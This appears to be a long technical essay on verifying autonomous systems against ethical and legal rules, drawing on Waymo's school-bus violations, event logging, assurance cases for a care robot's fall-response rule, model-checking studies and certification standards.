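The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school-run hours, and Waymo refused. In a memo quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, the district's lawyer counted five violations after Waymo announced software updates on 5 November. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. Violations after that date are stronger evidence, and the district's total had reached 24 by mid-January 2026.

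One of these had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of events on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

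The November fix changed which aim took priority, so it could not help a car that had received a false answer about the signals. A proof that the car never passes a bus it believes is active would have held during this incident. To prevent the incident, engineers would have had to treat the assistant as part of the system and decide, for example, whether one person's "No" should outweigh what the car's cameras detected.

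Another violation followed on 25 March, and the NTSB added it to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether a recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these incidents.

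NHTSA's total count of Waymo school bus incidents is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out. If NHTSA counted all 19 of Austin's early violations, it must know of at least 20 later ones, because it says most of the incidents came after the fix. Public reports from Austin describe only about six, so the public record would then be missing most of the later incidents.

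The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, even if most of them happened after it. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the eight school months after it, the monthly number would have fallen from 10 to fewer than 4. Growth in the fleet or closer observation would also raise the later count.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it. As of late November 2026, NHTSA had not ruled on the fix, and the NTSB investigation was still open. When that investigation began, CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in* reported that it was expected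 to take 12 to 14 months, which would put its end in early 2027.

### What a log has to contain

The bus cameras could show that a car broke the rule but not why. On video, a car with the wrong priority looks much the same as a car given a wrong answer by staff in Michigan. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports Waymo's explanation of the Atlanta incident, which was that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving and that the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible. According to NHTSA, the car went around the front of the bus and then past the extended stop arm on the other side. Only the car's internal data could establish whether it registered the arm at that point.

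NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows what an investigator has to ask for in such a case. For each incident, the agency asked for the exact software version, the time of any request for remote help, and how Waymo had learned of the event. It asked for video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after, along with the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. It also asked for a brief explanation of the decision and the number of times each car had ever encountered a stopped school bus.

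Ordinary event recorders store far less. In the United States, the recorder in a conventional car saves a few seconds of data, such as speed and braking, when it detects a crash or a similarly sudden change in speed. Driving smoothly past a school bus does not trigger a recording. United Nations Regulation 157 requires cars with automated lane keeping to record when the system switches on or off and when it asks the driver to take over. These records can help establish whether the person or the system was driving, but not why the car moved as it did.

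In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka argued that a robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store sensor data and relevant parts of its internal state. IEEE 7001, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for several groups, including users, accident investigators and lawyers, so that a buyer or regulator can specify a level for each.

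For the care robot, the rule determines what to record. To judge after an incident whether the robot met the four-minute deadline in R3', or its one-minute ban if the user declined help, an investigator would need these fields:

| Field | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Time of every HumanOnFloor event | When the deadline started, and whether repeated events extended the ban |
| Sensor data from before the first event | Whether the person fell earlier than the robot detected |
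| Time and audio of "Are you okay?" and any reply | Whether the user responded, and what they said |
| Values of userResponsive and humanAssents, with the time the rule read them | Which part of R3' applied |
| Current task, and the time the robot abandoned it | Whether another task delayed the call |
| Times at which the robot chose to call, dialled and got through | Whether the decision, the software or the network failed |
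| Versions of the software, rules and thresholds | What the robot was supposed to do on that day |
| Any action by an enforcer or a remote operator | Who or what made the final choice |

Suppose the log records a fall at 14:05 and a call at 14:08. The robot complied with R3' if the time is measured from when it detected the fall. But if the user's wearable sensor registered the impact at 13:50, the user lay there for 18 minutes before the robot called. The investigator therefore needs the raw data and, ideally, data from a second device.

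Such data includes continuous audio and video from someone's home, and keeping it is a serious intrusion. A robot could overwrite its recordings every hour and save them only when it detects a fall. But it would then erase the evidence of any fall it failed to detect, much as a crash recorder keeps no record of a violation that doesn't lead to a crash. Stakeholders would have to decide how long to keep the recordings and who may open them, just as they decide the other rules.

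### How authorities learn of violations

Federal rules require companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. Waymo reported the Santa Monica crash involving a child to NHTSA the same day. The school bus incidents involved no crash, so NHTSA did not learn of them through these reports.

Until July 2026, California police had no established way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation, as the Miami Herald describes. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new regulations in April. Under the DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), effective from 1 July, an officer who observes an alleged traffic violation may issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

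| Source | What produces a record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Federal crash reports | A crash that meets the reporting criteria | Violations without a crash |
| California's notices | An officer sees an alleged violation and issues a notice | Violations that no officer sees |
| Austin's bus cameras | A vehicle passes an equipped bus with its stop arm out | Violations of any other rule |
| The company's own monitoring | An event matches what the company looks for | Events its software misreads, and anything it does not disclose |

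Regulators can act on violations even when nobody is hurt. In November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars entered active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed a recall over closed lanes, although it knew of no collisions or injuries in those incidents.

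A count of notices is still a poor measure of compliance. It may fall because the cars improved or because fewer officers were on the street. It also omits how many school buses the cars encountered. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week across the country, but dividing Austin's violations by a national total would give a meaninglessly low rate. Waymo has also cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in Austin, but those drivers encounter far more buses. Without the number of encounters for each group, nobody can tell which breaks the rule more often, and the statistical bound from clean runs can't be applied to a period without notices.

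An auditor can use two independent records to estimate how many violations both missed. Suppose bus cameras record 20 violations, the company's logs contain 15, and 12 appear in both. The logs include 12 of the 20 violations the cameras recorded, or 60%. If they include 60% of all violations, the true total is 15 / 0.6 = 25. The two records together contain 23, so about two are missing from both. The estimate will be too low if the same conditions, such as heavy rain, cause both the cameras and the car to miss violations.

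For many ethical rules, a robot's own log may be the only evidence of compliance, and its developer usually controls that log. No inspector watches whether a care robot in someone's home calls for help in time or sends medical data to a company without consent, and two residents may not be able to tell that it treats them unequally. Developers can make later tampering detectable by sending a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log to an outside body, but this does not reveal events the robot never recorded.

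## Choosing methods for each rule and building the assurance case

A staged fall can show that the care robot's camera misses people on the floor, which a proof about the robot's decisions cannot show. But a team can't practically stage enough falls to cover every combination of events that a model checker can search. The team therefore has to combine methods, and the best combination differs from rule to rule.

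*Verifying Autonomous Systems* assigns methods to parts of a machine: formal proof for decisions, mathematical analysis and simulation for continuous control, and real-world tests for hardware. R3', the repaired rule about falls, depends on all three parts. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that compared whole systems instead. One group rated case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, such as how open the surroundings are and how quickly a human would have to take over. The group suggests rating verification techniques the same way and choosing one that suits the system. It calls its ratings subjective, and a single rating for a whole system also hides differences between rules. For example, the care robot receives a smoke alarm as a clear signal but may misunderstand a spoken refusal of help.

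### Five questions about a rule

A team can choose methods for a single rule by asking these questions in order:

1. Is the rule precise? If two people can disagree about whether a trace complies, no tool can settle the matter. The stakeholders have to rewrite the rule, or people have to judge samples of the robot's behaviour.
2. Can the robot sense the rule's conditions? If it often gets them wrong, a monitor or enforcer that uses the same data will too. The team then needs trials that measure the errors and, if possible, a second sensor.
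3. Can anyone undo a violation? If a late action repairs most of the harm, a monitor may be enough. Otherwise the team needs strong evidence before release and an enforcer during operation.
4. Can engineers inspect the decision-maker? A model checker can search the choices of a BDI agent or a RoboChart design. With a neural network, engineers usually have to filter its actions and test it.
5. Does a compliant action always exist? If not, the team has to change the rules or decide which one gives way before it builds an enforcer.

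| Question | R1, meal-time reminder | R2, smoke alarm | R3', fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise? | Partly, because a postponed reminder has no deadline | Yes | Yes, once the team decides when the robot reads the user's answer |
| Conditions easy to sense? | The time is, but the robot has to infer whether the user is busy | Yes | No, the robot can miss a fall or misread an answer |
| Violation reversible? | Usually | No | No |
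| Decision-maker open to inspection? | Yes, in a BDI or RoboChart design | Yes, in the same design | Yes, in the same design |
| Compliant action always available? | Yes, if the robot can speak | Yes, if it calls within a minute of the alarm and the phone line works | Yes, on the same conditions |

For R1, tests and a monitor are probably enough, as long as the stakeholders set a deadline for postponed reminders. If the user has diabetes and a late meal is dangerous, the team should treat R1 more like R2.

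R2 is precise, and its trigger is easy to sense, so it suits both a model check and a small enforcer that receives the alarm directly and has its own phone connection. R3' needs those methods as well as trials of the camera and the speech recognition, because an enforcer that mistakes a groan for a refusal will block the call.

| Method | Claim it supports | Assumption | Main cost | Failure it would miss |
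|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about a model | The decision program always chooses the response that R2 and R3' require | The model includes every relevant task, with realistic durations | Specialists' time to write the model and the formulas | The camera does not detect a fall |
| Runtime monitoring | The robot reminded the user on time today (R1) | The log and its clock are accurate | Storage of private data and review of alarms | The robot spoke, but the user could not hear it |
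| Enforcement | A call follows every smoke alarm that the enforcer receives (R2) | The alarm signal and the phone line work | A second controller that also needs verification | The smoke detector has a flat battery |
| Testing | The robot breaks R3' in at most a stated share of situations like those tested | The tests resemble real homes | Many simulated runs and staged falls | A smoke alarm sounds at an unlucky moment around a fall |
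| Record in use | The robot broke R3' this often in real homes | Someone detected the violations and counted the falls | Users bear the harm before anyone learns from it | A fall that no person or device reports |

### A fuel fault and an impossible turn

Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014), in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, applied both methods to the BDI agent that controls a simulated aircraft. They model-checked 23 properties, eight from the Rules of the Air and 15 from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good practice expected of a competent pilot even where no rule requires it.

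Model checking found a fault that the simulated flights had missed. The agent received a fuel reading at three points in each mission but deleted the old reading at only two of them. It could therefore hold two fuel readings at once and accept a route for which it had too little fuel. The simulated aircraft always carried enough fuel, so the fault never affected a flight. The researchers added the missing deletion, and the repeated check succeeded after about two hours.

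The simulator, in turn, exposed an error in the model. One rule forbids flying within 500 feet of another aircraft, so the researchers added positions, headings and speeds to the model. They then compared how close the aircraft came to an intruder approaching head-on in the model and in the simulator.

| Source | Smallest separation |
|---|---|
| Model with instant turns | 1,129 feet |
| Model with turns of 0.83° per second | 929 feet |
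| Flight simulator | 820 feet |

The first model let the aircraft change its heading instantly, which no real aircraft can do. Adding a realistic turn rate cut the difference between the model's separation and the simulator's from 309 feet to 109. In the corrected model, the agent obeyed the 500-foot rule at every sensor range the researchers tried between 16,700 and 20,000 feet, in one-metre steps. Since the model still overstated the separation by 109 feet in the case they compared, a more cautious team would require at least 609 feet in the model. They would also need flights with a real aircraft, because the simulator may contain errors too.

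Adding physical detail to a model can make a check cover fewer situations. In a simple model, the agent can receive either "intruder" or "no intruder", so the check covers its response to both. A model with positions includes only the encounters that its engineers set up. Webster and colleagues therefore suggest checking an agent against several models with different levels of detail.

The list of 23 properties also needs careful reading, because three legal requirements became the same formula. Pilots must turn right when they meet another aircraft head-on, take all possible measures to avoid a collision, and never fly dangerously close to another aircraft. For all three, the researchers checked this property:

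□(B intruderAircraft → ◇B emergencyAvoid)

The formula means that an agent that believes there is an intruder will eventually believe it has switched to emergency avoidance. It doesn't specify a right turn or a deadline. The researchers assume that the route planner, a separate component, will steer the aircraft correctly. An inspector who counted three verified rules would be counting one proof three times and overlooking the assumption about the planner.

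### Four success rates for one handover

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, added physical trials. Their robot, BERT 2, hands a person a part for a table they are building together. It should let go only when its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the part, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. The researchers required 95% of handovers to succeed in a factory and 60% in a laboratory.

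| Method | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| Model checking | 99.9995% |
| First simulation | 80 of 100 |
| Trials with ten people | 88 of 100 |
| Adjusted simulation | 87.8% of 500 |

Only the model-checking result meets the factory requirement. If the robot's true success rate were 95%, 100 independent trials would produce 88 or fewer successes less than 1% of the time. A team relying on the model alone would have approved a robot that failed about one handover in eight.

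The researchers traced the disagreement to three causes:

- In the formal model, the robot could never drop the object. The sensors were wrong 5% of the time, but the robot could keep checking them for up to 100 seconds, so these errors almost never mattered.
- In the simulator, the robot dropped the object far too often, in about 20% of runs. When the researchers made the real robot pick up and carry the object 100 times, it dropped it three times. They replaced the simulator's placeholder values for weights, materials and joint limits with more realistic ones.
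- The program that checked the success requirement started only when the sensors reported that the person was ready, so it ignored objects that the robot had dropped earlier. The researchers rewrote it to start when the robot grasps the object.

In seven of the real robot's 12 failures during the trials, it did not register the person's pull. In three it lost track of where the hand was relative to the object, and in two it dropped the object. Some people pulled more gently than the simulated human, so the researchers lowered the minimum pull in the simulator from 5 newtons to 1.

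The close match between 87.8% and 88% is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers tuned the simulator to the failures they saw in the trials. They acknowledge that it matched the rates of individual failures less closely than the total. A trial with new people would be an independent test, and it should include people unlike the original volunteers. Eight of those volunteers had experience in robotics, and all of them had practised until they succeeded three times in a row.

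Physical tests also corrected findings from simulation in a space debris removal project described by Farrell and colleagues. Engineers formalised 20 requirements for a robotic arm, proved some properties and monitored others. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced, but the limits of the real hardware caused problems for some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

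### A worked argument for R3'

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers divide a main claim into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence. According to *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), formal results traditionally enter the argument as references attached to pieces of evidence. The BERT 2 model omitted grip failures, and a bare reference to a successful model check would have hidden this, so engineers should state each model's assumptions in the argument.

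Suppose a company wants to claim that its care robot responds as R3' requires after at least 97% of falls in homes like those used in its trials. The robot asks "Are you okay?" as soon as it detects a fall and treats 30 seconds of silence as no response. The company divides the claim as follows.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| R3' is the right rule for these users | The stakeholders' decisions, and a check of the rules against the robot's purposes | A situation that nobody described |
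| The decision program chooses the required response for every combination of inputs | A model check of the design | A task or an input missing from the model |
| The robot detects falls | Staged falls, with a wearable sensor for comparison | Users who fall differently from the people in the trials |
| The robot recognises answers | Recorded speech that people have labelled | Accents, illness or background noise missing from the recordings |
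| The robot acts in time | Timed trials on the physical robot | A task that takes longer to abandon than those in the trials |
| The company learns of failures in use | A monitor, wearable sensors and a review of the logs | A fall that both the camera and the wearable sensor miss |

The model check assumes a maximum duration for each step, and the timed trials have to show that the robot keeps to it. Farrell and colleagues describe this division of work, in which each component guarantees a result as long as its assumptions hold, and engineers verify each component with the technique that suits it best.

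| Step | Longest duration |
|---|---|
| Detect the fall | 10 seconds |
| Ask the question and interpret the answer | 40 seconds |
| Abandon the current task | 60 seconds |
| Place the call | 45 seconds |
| Total | 155 seconds |

The total leaves 85 seconds before the four-minute deadline, even if the four minutes are counted from the fall. If engineers later find a task that takes 150 seconds to abandon, the total rises to 245 seconds and the argument fails, although the model-checking result has not changed.

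The company can also combine its measured results. Suppose it runs 300 trials each of fall detection, answer recognition and timing, and sees no failures. By the bound for clean runs, each failure rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. The chance that at least one of the three fails is then at most about 3%, the sum of the three bounds, even if the failures share a cause. But the company can be only 85% confident in the combined figure, because each of the three bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong. Raising this to 95% takes about 410 clean trials of each kind.

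This calculation leaves out the chance that R3' is the wrong rule or that the model lacks an important task, because nobody can randomly sample what people forgot. Farrell and colleagues consider it an open question how to combine results from different techniques into one defensible argument. They also ask how engineers can be sure that the techniques are checking the same property.

The guardrail that Calinescu and colleagues describe for R3' illustrates the danger. In their description, it prevents a call unless the user assents or something with higher priority, such as a smoke alarm, applies. Taken literally, this would stop the robot from calling for an unconscious user, the fault R3' was meant to fix. The description is probably shorthand, but a programmer who followed it would add a faulty guardrail to a correctly verified design. The company can guard against this by running the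 formula, the monitor and the guardrail on the same labelled traces, including one in which the user does not respond.

An assurance case also applies to only one version of a system. A software update introduced the school-bus fault in Waymo's cars, for example. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) presents a tool that rebuilds the argument whenever a formal specification or a verification result changes, and demonstrates it on a robot that inspects nuclear sites. This keeps the argument consistent with the latest proofs, but someone still has to decide whether staged falls tested on older camera software are good evidence about the current version.

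### From compliance to ethical acceptability

A robot could comply with R3' and still be unacceptable, for instance because it records its users all day. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter et al., 2022) offers a template for arguing that the use of a system is ethically acceptable in a particular setting. The template covers the principles of justice, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and respect for human autonomy. Transparency supports the argument for all four principles by letting people examine the evidence.

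For the care robot, evidence about R3' would mostly support the parts on harm and autonomy. The company would also have to show that the robot benefits its users and distributes benefits and risks fairly. If it recognised falls less reliably among wheelchair users, the average detection rate could still be high while they bore most of the risk. Porter and colleagues apply the template to an imaginary robo-taxi service. Their example shows how to organise such an argument but does not test whether regulators or users would make better decisions with it.

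### What certifiers and standards require

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as an independent body's decision that a system complies with regulations. The paper calls this a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. Its framework divides a system's behaviour into three layers so that certifiers can ask for different evidence about each.

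| Layer | What it covers | Example from the care robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Low-level control and immediate responses | Braking before it hits a person |
| Rules | Explicit rules for known situations | Following R1, R2 and R3' |
| Principles | Broad priorities for situations that the rules do not settle | Putting a user's life before privacy |

Engineers have established ways to test reactions, and the rules layer suits proofs and monitors that take a formula as input. Principles are the hardest to certify because people have to agree on them before anyone can check them. Fisher and colleagues add that a certifier may need to know why a system acted. For example, a car that speeds because it misread the limit needs a different repair from one that speeds to avoid an accident.

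None of the three documents below requires formal proof.

| Document | What it asks for | Role of formal proof |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous vehicles and other products | A safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, independent assessment, and continued monitoring after release | One possible kind of evidence |
| BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots | An assessment of ethical hazards, measures that reduce them, and checks on those measures | One possible check |
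| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logs, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | One possible way to support the documentation |

UL 4600 sets no pass mark for safety and leaves the ethics of a product's behaviour outside its scope, so a company could satisfy it without an argument like the one Porter and colleagues propose. BS 8611 covers ethical hazards such as deception and loss of privacy, but it is guidance. The AI Act is law, and it requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and probability thresholds that they set in advance, a requirement that fits a measured failure rate more naturally than a proof.

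The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. A care robot could fall into the second group if, for example, it counts as a medical device that an outside body has to assess.

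Aviation has gone further in recognising proofs. DO-333, a 2011 supplement to its software standards, lets developers use formal methods in place of some reviews and tests but does not require them to.

### Should regulators require proof?

Calinescu and colleagues would make verification a condition of deployment. The best argument for this is that some faults are severe, rare and easy for a model checker to find. No number of simulated flights with full tanks would have exposed the fuel fault in the unmanned aircraft. If a company can find such a fault with a two-hour check, it has little excuse for deploying the system to the public without one.

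Sceptics reply that a proof gives false confidence when a machine works among people and in changing surroundings. James Fetzer argued more generally in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that mathematics can establish facts about an abstract program, but only experience can show how a physical machine will behave. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* argues for proofs about decisions but accepts that nobody can have a precise model of the real world. BERT 2 shows how large such a model's error can be. Farrell and colleagues add that changes in a system's surroundings can invalidate earlier results, and that most deployed autonomous systems still work under tight restrictions, such as a fenced site or a limited set of users.

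These objections are convincing reasons not to treat a proof as sufficient, but much weaker reasons not to require one alongside other evidence, since tests have the same problem. The first BERT 2 simulation was also wrong, and a company that tests on one group of users may draw wrong conclusions about another. People are less likely to overestimate a proof if the certificate lists the proof's assumptions and the measured failure rate next to the result.

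A universal requirement for formal verification could still keep a learned controller off the market even if the controller helped more people than a verified rival with a poor camera. A narrower requirement would avoid this. If a component can be inspected and the rules are precise, developers would have to verify the component against those rules. For a learned controller, they would verify the filter around it and measure how the rest of the system performs.

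Even the narrower version needs an agreed statement of what to prove. Fisher and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications for verification tools, and that most standards said little about autonomy. If regulators required proof without supplying formulas, each company would write its own and would have a reason to choose one its product already satisfied. A duty to take "all possible measures" against a collision could again become a formula that requires only that the aircraft eventually enter an avoidance mode. Regulators could limit this by publishing, for each rule, a set of traces that any acceptable formula must classify correctly.
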